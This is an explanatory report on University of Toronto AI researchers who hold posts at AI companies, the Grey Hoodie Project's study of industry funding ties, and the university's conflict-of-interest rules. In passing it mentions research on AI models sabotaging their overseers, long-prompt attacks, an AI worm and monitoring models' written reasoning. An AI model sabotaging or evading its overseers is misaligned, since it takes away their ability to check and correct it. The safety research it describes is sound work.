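|---|---|---|
| Roger Grosse | Anthropic, alignment research | Since at least 2023 |
| David Duvenaud | Anthropic, head of alignment evaluations | June 2023 to October 2024 |
| Nicolas Papernot | Google Brain, research scientist | About a year, before he joined Toronto in 2019 |
| Daniel Roy | Google DeepMind, visiting researcher | Since the end of 2025 |
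| Jacob Tsimerman | OpenAI, AI safety | Announced in July 2026 |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Google, vice president | 2013 to 2023 |
| Sanja Fidler | Nvidia, head of its Toronto AI lab | 2018 to 2026 |
| Jimmy Ba | xAI, co-founder | 2023 to February 2026 |

In *Studying LLM Generalization through Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse described himself as a visiting researcher at Anthropic. His University of Toronto page now lists him as a Member of Technical Staff at the company.

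While on sabbatical at Anthropic, Duvenaud led a team of five that built tests to meet commitments in the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, according to his June 2026 CV. From June 2025 to March 2026 he also advised Workshop Labs, a company developing private AI models that serve their users' interests. During that time he told 80,000 Hours that governments might not let citizens have AI that is fully on their side, and Workshop Labs stood to gain if people agreed with him.

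Papernot spent a year at Google Brain just before joining the University of Toronto in autumn 2019, according to the university and USENIX, a computing association. A 2024 paper on unlearning also listed Google DeepMind as his affiliation. Schmidt Sciences lists current posts for him only at the university and at research institutes.

Roy, a professor of statistics, stepped down as research director of the Vector Institute to join Google DeepMind in London. Roy is on leave from Toronto and is not taking new students or postdoctoral researchers.

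Tsimerman, a mathematician, announced his move shortly after winning the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics. He had co-written a paper in 2025 on ways AI could kill most or all of humanity, and thinks the best place for him to work on safety is inside a machine learning lab. BetaKit reported in *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math's highest prize* (2026) that he was leaving the university, while the Toronto Star reported that he was taking a leave.

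Hinton joined Google in 2013, when it bought a start-up that grew out of his Toronto lab, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute. He left in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, though he also said Google had acted responsibly. He is now a strategic adviser to the institute and signed the October 2026 open letter. His 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics has probably brought his warnings a larger audience.

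### Students and alumni

Some of Grosse's students have gone into safety research at companies. Cem Anil, whom Grosse and Hinton supervised, had finished his doctorate and joined Anthropic's Alignment Science team by July 2024, according to his University of Toronto page. He and Juhan Bae were still students when they worked with Grosse at Anthropic on the 2023 influence study, which relied heavily on Bae's doctoral research. Max Kaufmann helped set up the UK government's AI Safety Institute before starting his doctorate under Grosse, and has since gone to Google DeepMind as a visiting student to work on monitoring the written reasoning of AI models.

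Other researchers from Toronto went to build models. Ilya Sutskever, a doctoral student of Hinton's, co-founded OpenAI and was its chief scientist until he left in 2024. He then co-founded Safe Superintelligence and became its chief executive in July 2025. The company says its only goal is to build a safe AI more capable than people, so his work there is hard to classify as either safety research or model building.

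Ba, another of Hinton's doctoral students, was a Toronto professor when he helped found Elon Musk's xAI. He and another co-founder, Tony Wu, left within 48 hours of each other in February 2026, and all 11 of Musk's co-founders had left by the end of March, according to DoNews' *xAI*. One of them, Guodong Zhang, had worked with Grosse and Duvenaud on training methods in 2018.

In November 2026, Zhang and two other former xAI founders launched the company Epochal. *Three xAI co-founders launch Epochal to teach AI to predict the future* (Constantin, 2026) describes its first tool, which lets AI agents browse the web as it was in the past. Duvenaud's language models trained only on old text have a similar purpose.

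A supervisor's interest in safety doesn't determine where a student goes to work. According to his University of Toronto page from April 2024, Harris Chan was still a doctoral student of Ba and Sheila McIlraith when he became a research scientist at Google DeepMind, where he worked on general agents.

### What company access makes possible

The 2023 influence study best shows what a university group can gain from working with a company. The Vector Institute lists 17 authors for it, including the three from Toronto. Nelson Elhage built the core software at Anthropic. The shift from shared words to shared themes appeared only in the larger models, so a team without access to those models might have concluded that influence functions do little more than match words.

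Even with company access, running the retraining tests for SOURCE and ASTRA on models that large would be very expensive, including for Anthropic.

Anil was the first of 34 authors on a 2024 Anthropic paper about attacks that use very long prompts, and Grosse and Duvenaud were the last two. All three also co-wrote the company's paper on sabotage evaluations.

Researchers can also keep access to a company's data after they leave. Duvenaud co-wrote the 2026 study of conversations with Claude after he had returned to Toronto. In 2024 he had written papers with Mrinank Sharma, one of the study's Anthropic authors. No university has a comparable collection of private conversations, but a professor may need only a collaborator at the company to study its collection.

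A company post helps some kinds of research more than others. The AI worm and K-FADE needed only models that anyone can download. Training data attribution is harder from outside a company, because companies that publish a model's parameters rarely publish its training data.

Researchers who work inside a company can also influence what it does. Duvenaud's team built tests that Anthropic needed to meet its safety commitments. Anthropic would have had less reason to use the same tests if an outside academic had proposed them.

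### Publication, independence and teaching

A company can limit what its researchers publish, or how they write about it. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) cites leaked documents in which Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone". Even when a company publishes freely, outsiders may be unable to check the work. For example, nobody can repeat the 2023 influence searches without access to Anthropic's research models and training data.

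Outsiders could still test one of the study's predictions without access to Anthropic's models: that a model which reads a fact in one order does not learn it in the other. Grosse said in his talk that Owain Evans and colleagues had since fine-tuned GPT-3 on made-up facts and found that it did no better than chance when they reversed the order. This is much stronger evidence than the influence scores alone.

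Independence matters most when academics judge how safe a company's AI is, as Papernot wants universities to do. A professor on Anthropic's staff could explain how its models work, but the public would have good reason to doubt that professor's judgment of their safety. If many of the best-qualified academics hold company posts, universities will struggle to find independent testers.

Some researchers still voice concerns about AI after working for a company. Duvenaud has been openly pessimistic about where AI companies are leading society, and Hinton became a prominent critic after leaving Google. But both spoke most openly after they left, so their cases are better evidence about former employees than about people who still hold dual appointments.

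The effect on students is mixed. New students cannot join Roy's group while he is on leave, but Bae and Anil gained access to much larger models because their supervisor was at Anthropic. Fidler's dual appointment brought research jobs to Toronto, whereas Roy went to London and Tsimerman planned to move to San Francisco. BetaKit reported in *U of T prof Sanja Fidler leaves as Nvidia's VP of AI* (2026) that she was the first employee of Nvidia's Toronto lab, which grew to just over 80 people. She also co-founded the Vector Institute and has said that its purpose was to slow Canada's brain drain.

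### The Grey Hoodie study

"The Grey Hoodie Project," by Mohamed Abdalla, then at Toronto, and Moustafa Abdalla, then at Harvard Medical School, examined how many computer science professors had financial ties to large technology companies. Its title refers to Project Whitecoat, a covert tobacco industry campaign to recruit sympathetic scientists. The study covered 267 research professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley, and 14 companies, including Google, Nvidia and OpenAI but not Anthropic, which had not yet been founded.

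For each professor, the researchers searched websites and CVs for three kinds of tie to the companies: grants or awards, funding during graduate or postdoctoral training, and past or present work, including internships. They recorded "unknown" if they could not find enough information.

| University | Company grant or award | None | Unknown | Grant or award, share of known cases | Any tie, share of known cases |
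|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toronto | 17 | 15 | 30 | 53% | 85% |
| MIT | 22 | 14 | 30 | 61% | 89% |
| Stanford | 20 | 16 | 25 | 56% | 86% |
| Berkeley | 18 | 27 | 33 | 40% | 79% |
| All four | 77 | 72 | 118 | 52% | 84% |

At Toronto, the true share of professors with a company grant or award could be anywhere from 27%, if none of the unknown cases had one, to 76%, if all of them did. The 53% figure is probably too high, because one line about a Google award was enough for a "yes", while a "no" required a fairly complete CV.

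Among professors who had published on AI ethics or fairness, 58% of the known cases had received a company grant or award, and 97% had some tie to a company. The share with a grant or award was also 58% among professors working on AI in general, so the companies may have been funding AI researchers broadly rather than targeting potential critics.

The study's larger gap is that it measured ties and not their effects. A professor who had a Google internship as a student counts as having a tie, even if the internship had no influence on later work. Abdalla and Abdalla say they cannot prove that companies intend to influence academics, and they do not question individual researchers' integrity. They argue that repeated contact with a funder can change which questions people ask without anyone noticing. That is plausible, and they cite research from other fields in which industry funding biased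 results. Testing it for AI would require comparing the questions and conclusions of researchers with and without such ties.

Imperial Tobacco stopped funding a conference at the University of Toronto's law faculty after law students helped get a pharmacy chain charged with selling tobacco to a minor.

Abdalla and Abdalla also say that the Vector Institute, which got about a third of its funding from industry, had said little about its funders' ethical problems. They complain that researchers there reduce fairness to mathematics, which suits companies that prefer technical solutions. *Fairness Through Awareness* is mathematical, but a company trying to avoid criticism would be unlikely to have chosen its main example, the tracking network that could steer minorities towards worse credit cards.

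#### Objections and proposed reforms

Some early readers objected that peer review already protects against bias. Abdalla and Abdalla reply that medicine also has peer review, yet public health researchers did not consider it an adequate defence against the influence of tobacco industry funding. Reviewers can find errors in a paper, but they can't tell which studies were never proposed because a sponsor would have disliked them.

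"The Grey Hoodie Project" concedes that its comparison with the tobacco industry is imperfect, since many people think technology companies have done more good than harm. It also accepts that critical research is nearly impossible without access to systems that companies keep secret, which is the main argument for dual appointments. It proposes laws requiring companies to give unaffiliated academics access. This would be better than relying on jobs at companies, if governments could make it work for models whose parameters and training data are trade secrets.

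They also propose separating AI ethics research from computer science departments and possibly sending industry money to national funding bodies instead of individual researchers. They think company funding is more acceptable for technical problems than for research on the companies' effects on society. AI safety work is often both, because a technical test of whether a model would sabotage its overseers also helps show whether the company should release it.

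### What the university requires

The University of Toronto allows and encourages outside work. Under its *Policy on Conflict of Interest* (1994), a full-time professor needs written approval to spend more than 20 days a year on one outside project, or to do paid outside work likely to exceed 45 days in total. One day a week at a company for 48 weeks would exceed both limits. The head of department decides whether the work would undermine the professor's teaching, research and other duties, and can require unpaid leave. A professor who wants to continue such work indefinitely may have to give up full-time status. Professors who work at most 75% of full time do not need approval for the outside work itself.

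These rules mainly protect the university's time and money. Once the head of department approves an activity, it no longer counts as a conflict of interest under the policy, even if the public might still see one. Professors normally name only the type of client in their request, and the head needs the Provost's permission to ask which company it is. Professors also report their paid activities each year, but the university keeps this information confidential. The main public safeguard is that professors must name the funders of their research when they publish it, unless they have permission not to.

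In May 2026 the University of Toronto was still collecting comments on a draft guideline that applies the policy to research with companies. One of its examples is a professor who has a role in a company and supervises students on research that could benefit the company. This would probably cover cases like Grosse's work with Bae and Anil at Anthropic. The guideline would allow such arrangements, which can be good for students, if they are disclosed and approved. Typical safeguards include keeping the professor out of certain decisions or having someone else review those decisions.

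The draft would do little to help outsiders find out who pays an academic. Abdalla and Abdalla propose that every researcher publish a full list of funding and past affiliations. Duvenaud's CV, which already comes close, lists 362,250 Canadian dollars from Google, Samsung and Nvidia between 2017 and 2019, about 11% of the total value of its listed grants and awards. Requiring such a list from every professor would cost the university very little and let a future study replace most of the "unknown" answers with facts.
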